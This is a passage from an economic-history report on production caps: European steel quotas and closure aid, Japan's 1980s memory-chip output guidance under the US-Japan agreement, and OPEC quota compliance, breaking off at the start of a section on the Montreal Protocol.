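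Klöckner fought the quotas and fines in court. In the European Court of Justice's *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1982), it argued that the Council had never properly given its assent, that the Commission owed every firm a minimum level of work, and that the system ignored the ban on subsidies. It repeated these arguments in *Klöckner-Werke v Commission* (1983), and added that officials had underestimated its capacity and had promised not to fine it. In a later case it pleaded necessity.

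The point about subsidies had some merit. By June 1983 the Commission had cleared payments of 31 million ECU for Klöckner and another German firm, Maxhütte, combined, and nearly 1.9 billion for the French firm Usinor. The Commission was telling Klöckner to leave plant idle while it competed with firms whose governments covered their losses. But the lawsuits did not end the quotas, which the Commission renewed repeatedly between 1981 and 1985.

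Together, the fines imply an excess of about 600,000 tonnes over five quarters. The Community made about 103 million tonnes of hot-rolled steel in 1984, so recorded cheating was around 0.5% of output. The true figure was surely higher, since some proceedings were still open and inspectors will have missed some violations. Alter and Steinberg, however, write that compliance on prices, quotas and subsidies remained poor after 1980. Some of this disagreement may be about what to measure, since excess tonnage can be traced through electricity bills and delivery papers, while secret rebates and soft government loans are harder to find.

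### The small Italian mills

Eleven of the 18 fined companies were Italian, which fits the reputation of the Brescia mills, although one of them was the state-owned giant Finsider. The other ten owed only 2.4 million ECU in total, equivalent to about 32,000 tonnes over quota. Klöckner alone exceeded its quota by almost fourteen times that tonnage.

These mills melted scrap in electric furnaces, which were cheap to build, and many made little except reinforcing bars for concrete. The quota formula suited them badly because a mill that made only bars could not offset a deep cut with better sales of another product, as a large firm could. The Commission recognised the problem in its 1981 quota decision. According to EUR-Lex, the decision let the Commission adjust the reference production of firms with small plants and a narrow range of products if the percentage cut passed a certain level.

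Many of the Italian minimills survived. *The Rise of Minimill Steel Producers in Italy and Spain, 1950–1990* describes them as resilient through the restructuring of the 1980s. Italy's crude steel capacity rose by 8.5% between 1977 and 1984, while capacity in Britain, West Germany, France and Belgium fell by 18 to 19%, according to Hansard (1985). Some of Italy's growth came before the quotas began. But by March 1985 Italy's private mills had also shut 2 million tonnes of rolling capacity, which was to be scrapped under the Commission's supervision.

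### Keeping foreign steel out

Higher prices inside the Community would have drawn in imports, so the scheme had to limit imports too. From 1978 the Commission negotiated limits with exporting countries, set reference prices for imports and applied its anti-dumping rules more strictly. Exporters such as Sweden and Finland agreed to keep to their traditional pattern of trade, which meant they could not change the total, switch to different products, send more to one member state, or bunch their deliveries into part of the year.

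Enforcement was sometimes crude. In 1984 and 1985 Swedish, Finnish and Spanish stainless producers waited abnormally long for import licences in Germany, France and Italy, although international trade rules made the licences automatic. The producers' governments had no legal power to impose export quotas on them, so Commission officials suggested that the companies talk to the competitors who had complained. Unlike Japan's shipbuilders, Europe's steelmakers sold mostly at home, where a government can control the market.

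### Aid in exchange for closure

Quotas did not close any mills, so the Commission used the subsidies that governments wanted to give steel firms to bring about closures. The coal and steel treaty banned subsidies, but a 1981 code allowed them temporarily, provided that the firm cut capacity and could survive without them by the end of 1985. According to the WTO, governments had to end emergency aid first, then aid for operating losses, and all payments by 31 December 1985.

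In June 1983 the Commission ruled on nine countries' plans. Its *Fifth Report on the Application of the Rules for Aids* (1984) records that these countries had already carried out or promised cuts of 18.4 million tonnes a year in hot-rolled capacity since 1980, and that it demanded another 8.3 million. The Commission released aid in instalments as closures went ahead, and could suspend payments to a firm that broke its quota. This was a stronger threat than a fine to firms that depended on subsidy, but a weak one to Klöckner.

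The Commission opened proceedings against France, Italy and Belgium in 1981 over aid they had paid before it was approved or had not declared, and it opened further proceedings against six countries in 1983. West Germany went to court over the aid the Commission had allowed in Belgium, France, Italy and Britain.

The table combines the aid figures in that report with capacity and job figures from Hansard (1987). The aid column totals all the aid the Commission had cleared by June 1983, with or without conditions. Loans and guarantees are included at face value, so the column overstates the cost to taxpayers.

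| Country | Aid (billion ECU) | Capacity in 1980 (million tonnes) | Capacity change by January 1986 | Aid per tonne removed (ECU) | Change in jobs, 1980–84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 4.3 | 51.9 | −12.9% | 640 | −22.7% |
| Italy | 10.3 | 36.9 | −17.6% | 1,580 | −24.1% |
| France | 7.6 | 26.9 | −20.0% | 1,420 | −18.9% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8 | 22.8 | −20.9% | 1,210 | −44.8% |
| Belgium | 3.9 | 16.0 | −18.3% | 1,330 | −17.7% |
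| Netherlands | 0.5 | 7.6 | −22.8% | 300 | −10.9% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 5.2 | −24.8% | 420 | −14.9% |
| Community | 33.1 | 172.6 | −16.4% | 1,170 | −25.4% |

About 152,000 steelworkers lost their jobs in four years. A third of them were in Britain, where the losses came early. The Community helped to pay for early retirement and income support, but in December 1980 ministers refused the Commission 112 million units of account for social measures. They disagreed about which budget the money should come from.

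Countries that gave more aid did not close more steel capacity. The Netherlands and Luxembourg gave the least and made the largest percentage cuts, while Italy gave about five times as much per tonne removed as the Netherlands. Closure was the condition for receiving aid, but most of the money covered losses, debts and new equipment.

The deadlines slipped as well. In March 1985 ministers extended aid for operating losses by a year and let governments exceed the totals set in 1983, according to Hansard (1985). That month the Netherlands had made only 82,000 tonnes of the 950,000 tonnes of cuts it owed, and France was more than a million tonnes short, according to an answer in Parliament. The table shows that both had met their minimums by January 1986, so the final deadline did matter.

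Aid for closures was to stay legal after 1985, and the European Commission's *Rules on aid and financial transfers to the steel industry after 1985* (1985) describes how an independent valuer would assess a plant's remaining book value and expected future earnings. For an old mill that still covered its running costs, the payment could equal those future earnings. For a modern mill making losses, it could not exceed the depreciation still to come. Owners would have to repay the money if they later added capacity without permission. On either basis, compensating the owner of a steel plant in a slump is cheap, but compensating the owner of a leading-edge fab would be expensive because the fab is both new and very profitable.

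### A private copy in stainless steel

Cold-rolled stainless steel never came under the official quotas, so its producers agreed on quotas among themselves. Their first agreement, in January 1983, lasted less than six months. The second took effect in October 1986, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 July 1990* (1990) reproduces much of it.

Eleven companies took fixed percentages of the market, which they converted into tonnages every quarter. They could trade quotas and carry them over, as in the official scheme. The fine was 125 ECU per excess tonne at first and later 250, compared with the Commission's 150 for special steels. Each company deposited promissory notes or bank guarantees in advance, so the others could collect fines without suing. Sweden's Avesta and Finland's Outokumpu, which had stayed out in 1983, joined this time, and the agreement covered almost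 every producer selling in the Community.

The quota agreement held while demand for stainless steel grew strongly in 1987, and its members still raised prices, by 5 to 7% for early 1988 alone. By February 1988 they had collected only about 300,000 ECU in fines. This is some evidence that a few well-organised producers can keep to quotas when customers want more. But the quotas were shares of forecast demand and grew with it, so no producer had to turn away a rising share of orders. Even so, British Steel contested one fine, arguing that its customer would otherwise have run short and might have complained to Brussels.

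Commission inspectors searched the companies' offices in April 1988, and the members formally ended the agreement that October. The companies argued that officials had known about it all along. Eurofer had tried to give a copy to a senior official in 1986, but he refused to take it and warned that the Commission could not tolerate such a deal. The Commission still reduced the fines a great deal, partly because years of official quotas might have confused the companies about what was legal.

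The stainless cartel ran alongside the official quotas and ended at most a few months after them. Between 1993 and 1994, stainless producers colluded again by fixing the surcharge they added for the cost of alloys, according to Agence Europe's *Commission imposes €3 168 000 fine on ThyssenKrupp Stainless AG* (2006).

### The second attempt, 1993 to 1994

When steel prices fell again in the early 1990s, producers in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to intervene. This time most governments refused to give it the powers to do so. Germany had been alone in opposing intervention in 1980, but by then Britain and France had also moved towards free markets, and governments were tired of funding the steel industry.

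The Commission therefore had to rely on voluntary cuts, and it encouraged steelmakers to agree among themselves to remove 19 million tonnes of capacity. After months of talks it had found 11 million, and in October 1994 it gave up, according to European Voice (1995). Demand was recovering by then. It grew by 5% in 1994, and the Union's steel output rose from 132 to 139 million tonnes. A firm that had declined to offer a plant for closure in 1993 could have benefited from keeping it a year later.

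### Did the quotas close mills or keep them open?

There is a good case that quotas by themselves kept weak mills open. They divided the market according to past output, so an efficient mill could not take orders from an inefficient one unless it bought the quota. They also raised prices for everyone, which let each firm wait for its rivals to close first. According to a German analysis of the period in German History in Documents and Images, steelmakers accepted losses for years in the vain hope that competitors would drop out, and subsidies helped to delay the adjustment.

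The best evidence that the aid code did force closures is the list of extra cuts the Commission demanded in June 1983. These made up 59% of Italy's total cut and 74% of the Netherlands', so the code probably forced closures there that the governments had not planned. In Britain and France the share was only 11 or 12%, and Britain had already decided to shrink British Steel. Governments may also have made some of their earlier promises with the code in mind, since they knew their aid would need approval.

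The failure of 1994 supports the same conclusion, though the recovery makes it hard to be sure. The Commission had overseen a net capacity cut of about 28 million tonnes when it had compulsory quotas and large subsidies to withhold, while it found 11 million tonnes of cuts when it had neither. Most likely, the aid conditions closed mills and the quotas allowed time for the closures, but the quotas also protected some mills that competition would have shut sooner.

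Closing mills did little to reduce the supply of steel. Output in 1984 was about 60% of the industry's 1980 capacity and about 71% of the capacity left in January 1986. Some 40 million tonnes of capacity was still idle. If anything besides weak demand held output down, it was the quotas, which the Commission kept renewing after the closures it had asked for were complete.

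## Japan's controls on memory chips, 1985 to 1991

Unlike the European Commission, which could fine steelmakers that exceeded their quotas, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had no power to fine chipmakers. In the spring of 1987 it nevertheless asked them to make about a third fewer chips than they had at the end of 1986. This is the closest precedent for a cap on leading-edge chips, though MITI's real aim was to raise export prices, because Japan had agreed with the United States to stop its firms selling below cost.

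### The memory chip and the 1985 slump

Most of the dispute concerned DRAMs (dynamic random access memories), which hold the data a computer is working on. Buyers can generally swap one maker's DRAM for another's. About every three years the industry brought out a new generation with four times the capacity: the 64K chip (about 64,000 bits) in 1979, the 256K in 1982 and the 1M in 1985.

In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) explains why DRAM prices are so unstable. Most of the cost lies in research and plant, while the materials and labour for one more chip cost very little. Unit costs also fall as a maker gains experience. So when demand weakens, each firm keeps its factory running and cuts its price. Idling the factory would save a DRAM maker almost nothing, whereas a steelmaker that idles a furnace at least saves on scrap and electricity. In 1985 chip output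 kept growing rapidly while prices fell steeply.

Japanese DRAM makers belonged to large electronics groups, often backed by a bank, and they kept investing through downturns. Between 1978 and 1985 they spent an average of 28% of sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American firms. Their share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to 75% in 1986.

Fifteen American firms made 4K DRAMs in the 1970s, but by the end of 1985 only Texas Instruments and the much smaller Micron still made DRAMs for sale. IBM and AT&T made them for their own machines, and IBM was still the world's largest producer years later, according to Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992). Almost all the American firms that left the market therefore did so before any government restrained output.

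Micron filed a complaint in June 1985 accusing Japanese firms of dumping, which in this case meant selling below an official estimate of cost plus a normal profit. Intel and two other companies filed a similar complaint over EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. In December the US Commerce Department opened a case of its own on DRAMs of 256K and above. Its provisional duties on these chips averaged about 40%.

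The Japanese firms were probably not doing anything unusual by charging low prices. The only one that gave the department usable profit figures had earned more than 8% on its 64K chips in the first half of 1985. According to *Flawed Policy*, Jeffrey Hart's 1997 review in Issues in Science and Technology, the economist Kenneth Flamm later argued in a book that normal market forces would produce such prices. A firm whose costs fall with experience can sensibly sell below its current average cost to build up volume.

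### A price floor for each company

The United States and Japan reached a settlement on 30 July 1986 and signed it in September. The United States suspended the dumping cases on EPROMs and higher-capacity DRAMs. In return, each Japanese exporter reported its costs to the Commerce Department, which calculated the lowest price that company could charge in the United States each quarter. Because each company had its own minimum price, a low-cost producer could still undercut the others.

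The agreement set no limit on output. It did say that both governments should avoid policies that stimulate "inordinate increases" in production capacity, according to *Japan* (1988), a panel report from GATT, which oversaw world trade before the WTO.

The agreement was vaguer about sales outside the United States and Japan. Both governments recognised "the need to prevent dumping", and Japan would "monitor, as appropriate" its firms' costs and export prices. American chipmakers had insisted on covering these countries because, if the price floors applied only in the United States, Japanese firms could take their customers everywhere else, and American computer makers would pay more for memory than their foreign competitors. US officials took the wording as a promise to stop cheap sales, but MITI later denied this.

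In a secret side letter, the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign chipmakers would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and said it thought this could be achieved. Their share at the time was 8.5%. Because the letter was secret, both governments could deny that they had divided up the market, but the United States still held Japan to the figure.

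### Cutting output by forecast

Japan now had to raise the prices of chips that private firms made and sold. According to Irwin, MITI responded the only way it knew how, by reducing the quantity firms exported.

The ministry's main instrument was a quarterly forecast. Officials sent questionnaires to chipmakers and large users, drafted a report on supply and demand, and put it to a committee of producers, users and academics. The ministry published the forecast and explained to manufacturers that their production should match it. The ministry did not give each firm a share of the total, and firms that agreed on shares themselves would have broken Japan's competition law. Irwin says the ministry saw the cuts as a step towards a legal recession cartel like the shipbuilders'.

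In February 1987 the ministry told companies to reduce first-quarter production to 23% below the level of the last quarter of 1986. In March it asked for 32% below that same level in the second quarter. These figures come from a paper that Japan gave to US officials in April 1987, which the GATT panel later quoted. Irwin puts the February request at 10%, perhaps because he measures from a different starting point.

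The first request arrived a third of the way through the quarter. If firms had made as many chips in January as in late 1986, they would have had to produce about 35% below that rate in February and March to comply. Wafers also spend weeks or months in a fab, so starting fewer of them would have reduced the supply of finished chips only gradually.

Cutting output also tended to raise the price floors. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $150 million a quarter, and each chip costs another 50 cents. The average cost is $2.00 if it makes 100 million chips that quarter and about $2.45 if it makes 77 million, so a floor based on cost rises too. Japan told the panel that unit costs go up when production falls. Steel quotas did not raise the Commission's minimum prices in this way, because those prices did not follow each mill's own costs.

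MITI could not order a chipmaker to obey the forecast, but it controlled export licences. Exporters already needed these for chips, under rules meant to keep advanced technology from communist countries. From November 1986 officials also used the applications to check prices. Some exporters split contracts into consignments small enough to need no licence, so in January 1987 the ministry lowered the threshold from 1 million yen to 50,000. The number of applications almost doubled, and some licences took several months. Japan said it had never refused a licence because of price. But according to Irwin, a firm that ignored the ministry might wait unexpectedly long for its licences.

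Some firms kept producing as before. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative, both in cutting output and in keeping to its American price floor, although its parent was one of the two American DRAM sellers that stood to gain most from higher prices. The Japanese makers' trade association felt that the ministry had abandoned it in the negotiations. The makers had also not agreed how to share a cut, whereas Japan's shipbuilders had done so before they scrapped any docks.

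### Chips in car boots

The first American price floors were based on old cost figures and nearly doubled the US price of a 256K DRAM by late September 1986. The next quarter's floors were lower because they used better data. Chips stayed cheap elsewhere, so traders bought them in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 was worth up to $50,000 a trip.

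The price floors did not apply inside Japan, where chips that firms did not export to the United States pushed prices down. Brokers bought these chips and resold them abroad on the grey market, which consists of dealers whom the manufacturers do not control. This market handled perhaps 15% of DRAM sales in early 1989, according to an industry estimate in *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm, 1993).

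According to Flamm, MITI eventually used four controls to close these routes. In practice, it licensed exports only if they were priced above a minimum it had set. It made foreign buyers register, and it required a certificate from the original manufacturer with every shipment, much as the European Commission had done for steel. It also gave informal guidance on how many chips should go to each region. Japan told the GATT panel that it did not set minimum prices. Flamm reports that the system worked well for manufacturers' own exports, which mattered because Japanese firms by then made 80 to 90% of the world's DRAM sales.

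The controls did not restrict domestic sales, so the incentive to smuggle remained. Prices inside Japan fell further below export prices, and the gap was still large in 1988.

### The 100% tariffs

In late January 1987 the United States gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement. US officials calculated that Japanese DRAMs were selling in third countries at an average of 59% of what the agreement treated as fair value. In March the CIA lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs below the price floor in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed their Japanese counterparts the invoices.

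On 17 April President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on Japanese goods worth $300 million a year, including laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools, but no chips. The administration chose products that big chipmakers such as NEC, Toshiba and Hitachi also exported, and that American shoppers could mostly buy from other suppliers. It attributed $135 million of the total to cheap chip sales in third countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on foreign firms' chip sales in Japan.

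The chipmakers then followed the ministry's guidance more closely, and some officials were reportedly pleased with the tariffs for this reason. The administration lifted the third-country part of the tariffs in two stages, in June and November 1987, as export prices rose. The timing suggests that a foreign threat to the firms' other products achieved what six months of requests had not, but it is not conclusive because demand for chips was recovering during the same months.

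American chipmakers also complained about the production cuts. Their association accused MITI of creating artificial shortages. The association wanted Japanese firms to charge more but not sell less, a position Irwin calls baffling.

### The European complaint

European computer makers had to pay the higher prices but had no say in the agreement. The European Community complained to GATT, whose Article XI banned export restrictions other than duties and taxes. Japan replied that it was only watching prices, that none of its requests were legally binding, and that companies cut back in their own interest.

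In March 1988 the GATT panel ruled against Japan. Article XI referred to "measures", so a restriction did not have to be a law. An informal request counted as a restriction if firms had sufficient reason to comply and the restriction depended essentially on government action. The panel found that both conditions were met. Firms knew their government had made a commitment to the United States and had the data to identify anyone who sold below cost. They had also gone on producing and selling between September 1986 and January 1987, when the pressure was weaker. The panel also ruled that licence delays of up to three months were a restriction in themselves.

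Japan's own defence helped show how much the cut depended on the state. Japan told the panel that monitoring "helped to stamp out suspicion among companies that others were cheating", and that the mechanism would collapse if manufacturers pursued only their own profits. This is the four-firm problem again, and here only the ministry could see every company's costs and prices.

The panel ruled on the system as a whole. It found that the production forecasts made the export restrictions more effective, but did not decide whether a production limit would break the rules if it applied equally to chips for home and foreign buyers. Japan's ambassador still disputed that the forecasts restricted exports, according to SUNS (1988). Raghavan (1989) reported in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* that in March 1989 Japan said it would collect price information only after chips had left the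 country. Europe had objected to paying more for chips, but later that year it negotiated its own minimum prices with Japan to protect European chipmakers.

### Prices and volumes

The US government gave the panel these European contract prices:

| Date | 256K DRAM | 1M DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1986 | $2.50 | n/a |
| 8 December 1986 | $1.75 | n/a |
| 23 March 1987 | $1.90 | n/a |
| 4 May 1987 | $2.15 | $16.00 |
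| 29 June 1987 | $2.50 | $16.00 |
| 5 October 1987 | $2.75 | $17.60 |

The price of the 256K chip rose by 57% between December 1986 and October 1987, but that October it was only 10% higher than in August 1986. Part of the rise came from the weaker dollar. According to Japan's own figures, the price of a representative 256K chip going to Europe was 286 yen in September 1986 and about 297 yen the following August. Even so, it was unusual for a DRAM to hold its price for a year. Flamm describes the rise in memory prices in 1987 and 1988 as the first substantial and sustained increase in the industry's recorded history, after twenty years of decline.

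The increases were larger in other markets. Singapore told the panel that its DRAM prices had risen by half, from $1.80 to $2.70, and that deliveries that once took four to six weeks now took up to three months. According to Irwin's figures, the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988.

The size of the fall in output is harder to establish. The ministry requested a 32% cut, but the panel concluded only that the ministry's forecasts had helped to reduce production. The United States told the panel that Japan's semiconductor exports had increased significantly since the agreement. Those exports included every type of chip, so DRAM exports could still have fallen, but the claim is a reason not to assume that output fell by the full 32%.

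### What caused the 1988 shortage

DRAMs became scarce in 1988, when computer makers were expanding quickly. Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to that surge in demand and to the earlier production cuts, which by then had affected decisions about new capacity. Flamm puts more weight on the restraint of investment, which he says MITI began and the firms then continued on their own.

In November 1987, Japan said it was no longer restricting the production or supply of chips in any way. If that is right, the official cuts cannot have directly caused the shortage. Irwin, however, describes the ministry's intervention as becoming less pronounced only from 1989. Either way, a fab that nobody had started to build in 1987 could not supply chips in 1988, so the restraint would have affected supply even after the guidance ended.

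Two comparisons suggest that demand was not the only cause of the DRAM price spike. A worldwide boom should have raised DRAM prices in Japan as well, but Irwin notes that long-term contract prices there were largely unchanged. Japanese makers tend to favor long-standing customers in a shortage, which could explain some of the difference. EPROMs, which had the same kind of price floors, had no price spike. Intel and other American firms had never stopped making them, so Japanese producers had much less power over the price. The floors therefore seem to have done the most damage where nearly all the supply came from one country's firms, as it does now for the most advanced logic chips.

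The move to the 1M chip may have made the shortage worse. In May 1987 a 1M DRAM cost more than seven times as much as a 256K in Europe but held only four times as much data, so a buyer who could not get 256K chips would have paid nearly twice as much per bit for the newer kind. This premium suggests that the new production lines were not yet making working chips cheaply or in large numbers. Flamm notes that the 1M generation also completed the industry's switch to a different manufacturing process. But Irwin does not list production difficulties among the causes of the shortage, and the evidence for them is weaker than for demand or low investment.

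On balance, the boom set off the shortage, and the earlier restraint left the industry less able to respond. The episode does not show that MITI could have held output down when customers wanted more, because MITI made its deepest cuts while chips were still selling below the price floors and began to relax its controls before the shortage was at its worst.

### Who gained and who paid

Japanese producers earned a scarcity rent, the extra profit that comes from limited supply. Market analysts estimated that they made $1.2 billion in profit on 1M DRAMs alone in 1988, though the boom would have produced some of this anyway. Among American firms, Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs brought in as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988.

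Irwin also cites rough calculations by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott, who estimate that buyers lost $1.2 billion, while foreign producers gained $835 million and American producers $260 million. So about 70 cents of every dollar that buyers lost went to foreign chipmakers, the firms the policy was aimed at. They also estimate that the agreement added about 2,300 American semiconductor jobs, which works out at more than $500,000 per job in costs to buyers. Another estimate suggests that computer manufacturing lost a job for every one saved in DRAMs.

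Computer makers outside Japan also fell behind their Japanese competitors, who could buy chips at home without a price floor. For this reason, Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that the floor hurt American industry more than Japanese. Bartl (2015), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, goes further, saying the agreement "crippled" American electronics. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rapid growth of the computer industry, which helped cause the shortage.

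In his book, Flamm finds that chip users lost much more than Japanese producers gained, and that a cartel guided by the ministry became a private one. In 1989, when the ministry was intervening less, US chip prices were still well above estimates of the official price floors. Irwin thinks Japanese firms may have learned to coordinate through export rationing.

American chip users complained from the start but did not organise until the price spike. In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby of computer makers, and US trade officials told it to work out a common position with the chipmakers. In October 1990 the two industries agreed to drop the price floors and keep the target of a 20% foreign share of the Japanese market. The new agreement of June 1991 did both, and the United States removed its last tariffs. Foreign firms' share briefly passed 20% at the end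 of 1992.

### No Americans return, and Samsung grows

Higher prices did not bring back the American firms that had left. Motorola bought unfinished DRAMs from Toshiba and had them assembled in Malaysia, which avoided the price floors. In June 1989 six companies, including Intel and Hewlett-Packard, put up $50,000 each to start a joint manufacturer called US Memories, with IBM's support. It collapsed in January 1990 because it could not raise enough money and large buyers such as Apple would not commit to buying its chips. DRAMs were very profitable at the time, but a new plant would not have sold any until years later, when the market might have changed. Irwin thinks the firms were right to stay out, since microprocessor sales were growing faster and earned more.

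Japanese makers opened production lines in the United States, where the price floors on exports from Japan did not apply. The agreement did not bind South Korean firms, which were in the same position as South Korea's shipyards had been when Japan was limiting its own. Irwin says that higher DRAM prices accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. By the time he wrote, Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker.

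In April 1992 Micron accused the Korean firms of dumping too, and the Commerce Department provisionally put Samsung's dumping margin at 87%. South Korea offered to monitor export prices and buy more American chips, in a deal modelled on the Japanese agreement. Micron opposed the deal because it expected high duties, and the department did not pursue the offer. After the Korean firms supplied their actual costs, the department set Samsung's final margin at 0.74%.

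## Caps on goods that buyers still wanted: oil and CFCs since the 1980s

Two other regimes have tried for decades to hold down output of goods that buyers still wanted, which MITI never had to do for long with memory chips. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set output quotas for its members since 1982. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. OPEC's members have exceeded their quotas most of the time, while the CFC cap held except for one large violation.

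### How OPEC divides up its output

OPEC's ministers must agree unanimously on total output and on each member's share. Since 2016 Russia, Kazakhstan and several other exporters have joined them in a wider group, OPEC+. Each country has a baseline, which works like a steel mill's reference production, and its quota is the baseline minus a cut. Nazer and Pescatori (2022) point out in *OPEC and the Oil Market* that OPEC has no formal way to make a member comply.

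They also looked at 101 OPEC meetings between 1987 and 2019, of which 24 ended in a cut. The best predictor of a cut was an oil price below its recent trend. So OPEC, like the steelmakers, has mostly cut when the market was weak. But even in a slump, a Gulf state can usually sell an extra barrel for several times what it costs to pump, which means it is always tempted to exceed its quota.

### Reserves and capacity on paper

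In the 1980s OPEC members argued over whether past output, population, oil reserves or capacity should decide their quotas. During this dispute Kuwait raised its reported reserves by about 40% without a matching discovery. Within a few years Abu Dhabi had roughly tripled its figure, and Saudi Arabia had raised its own from about 170 billion barrels to more than 250 billion. The timing suggests they were trying to win larger quotas, although OPEC never openly adopted a formula based on reserves. It does not prove the new figures were false, because the foreign companies that ran these fields until the 1970s had often estimated cautiously.

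Building capacity is a more direct way to get a bigger quota. *On quota violations of OPEC members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) models a member that builds spare capacity to strengthen its claim, at the risk of punishment if it then pumps too much. The paper's data for 1995 to 2007 fit the model. A quota that depends on capacity therefore gives members a reason to build more of it. The European Commission gave steelmakers the same incentive when it raised the quotas of those with new plant.

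OPEC+ has tried to settle the question with an outside audit. A US consulting firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, assessed the capacity of most members, and the results were to become the baselines from 2027. Because of sanctions, a non-US firm would assess Russia and Venezuela, and Iran's figure would be its average output from August to October 2026, Argus Media reported. That rule rewards Iran for pumping as much as it can in those three months. AFP's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that ministers postponed the decision on 29 November 2026, possibly until June 2027. Iraq had reportedly rejected its assessment. Xinhua's *Iraq denies plans to leave OPEC, emphasizes production quota reevaluation* (2026) reports that five months earlier, Iraq's oil ministry had denied reports that the country might leave OPEC if it did not get a higher quota.

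The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left OPEC on 1 May 2026 after a dispute over its quota. It said it wanted to prioritise expanding capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. By September it was pumping 3.9 million barrels a day on OPEC's figures, 470,000 more than its old quota allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). The UAE's state oil company disputes the data. One analyst attributes the rise mainly to the country's willingness to take risks in shipping oil during that year's war with Iran, and less to its freedom from quotas. The US government estimates that OPEC's share of global crude output could fall from 35% to 31% without the UAE, according to Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

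### Do members keep to their quotas?

Nazer and Pescatori calculated how far output exceeded quotas in each decade:

| Period | OPEC | Saudi Arabia | Kuwait | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–89 | 11% | 2% | 38% | 50% |
| 1990–99 | 5% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 2000–09 | 12% | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| 2010–19 | 16% | 10% | 22% | 16% |

The last row is the least reliable, because OPEC gave its members no individual quotas for much of that decade and the calculation fills the gap with averages. Monthly figures also show that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas in 96% of the months between 1982 and 2009, and that its nine main members overshot by an average of 1.8 million barrels a day. When a member pumped less than its quota, the reason was often a strike or an accident.

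Changes in OPEC quotas explain less than 2% of the monthly changes in the main members' output. Ministers may set quotas low because they expect some cheating, but output should still rise and fall with the quotas. Countries also don't pump noticeably less after they join OPEC. Members extract a smaller share of their reserves each year than other producers, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once the comparison allows for investment risk and reserves per person. This loss of significance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison covered only 42 countries and few non-members have reserves like Saudi Arabia's. Most likely, Saudi Arabia holds back some oil for its own reasons and the quotas add little.

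Researchers also disagree about which OPEC members cheat. Parnes (2019), in *Heterogeneous noncompliance with OPEC's oil production cuts*, ranks Saudi Arabia among the members that exceed their quotas most often and by the most, and the UAE and Kuwait among those that do so least. This nearly reverses the table's first row, so the ranking probably depends on which years a study covers and how it measures the excess.

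### Saudi Arabia's price war and today's compensation cuts

In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia acted as the swing producer, cutting its own output to offset what other OPEC members pumped over quota. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to little more than 2 million in mid-1985. It then stopped making these cuts and offered refiners contracts that tied the price of crude to what the refined products later sold for. This guaranteed refiners a margin, and they bought heavily. Saudi output roughly doubled within months. The price of oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to about $10 in mid-1986, and in December OPEC members agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18.

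Griffin and Xiong (1997) conclude in *The Incentive to Cheat* that punishing cheats is Saudi Arabia's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the other members do. Punishment is still expensive, because low prices hurt the punisher and the members that complied as well as the cheats. Its effect also wore off. By 1990 Kuwait and the UAE were so far over quota that Iraq listed this among its grievances before invading Kuwait. The threat also depends on idle wells that the punisher can open within weeks, and a chipmaker running at full capacity has no equivalent.

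Saudi Arabia used a milder version of this tactic in 2025. It pressed OPEC+ to restore output faster than planned, partly to punish overproducers with lower prices and partly to win back customers, according to Nairametrics' *OPEC output falls short in May as members cut oil* (2025). That May, the eight countries involved were still producing almost 400,000 barrels a day more than their combined target, mainly because of Kazakhstan.

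Since 2020 OPEC+ has also asked members to make up for overproduction by later producing below quota. For example, a country that exceeds its quota by 100,000 barrels a day for three months can make up for it by pumping 50,000 barrels a day below quota for six months. The European Court's adviser had rejected this kind of later offset for steel.

By July 2025 six members had run up a debt of 4.78 million on this measure in 19 months, an average of about 250,000 barrels a day. Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025) gives their repayment schedule, which rises from 261,000 barrels a day in August 2025 to 829,000 in June 2026, with 69% of the total due in the last five months. The debt then grew. The schedule had left 2.8 million for March to June 2026, but a new one in April raised that to 3.8 million, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd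 of excess oil production*. Kazakhstan owed most of it. Members pay no interest or fine on the debt, even if they delay repayment.

Al Riyadh Daily's *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting* reports that ministers reaffirmed the compensation rule at their next meeting. By then, war had made the rule irrelevant. An analyst told AFP that OPEC+ would enter 2027 pumping more than 2 million barrels a day below its quotas, because fighting in the Gulf and between Russia and Ukraine had disrupted several members' oil industries.

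### The Montreal Protocol's timetable

The Montreal Protocol capped each country's production of CFCs and also its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Governments tightened the timetable twice, in 1990 and 1992, and arrived at these steps:

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
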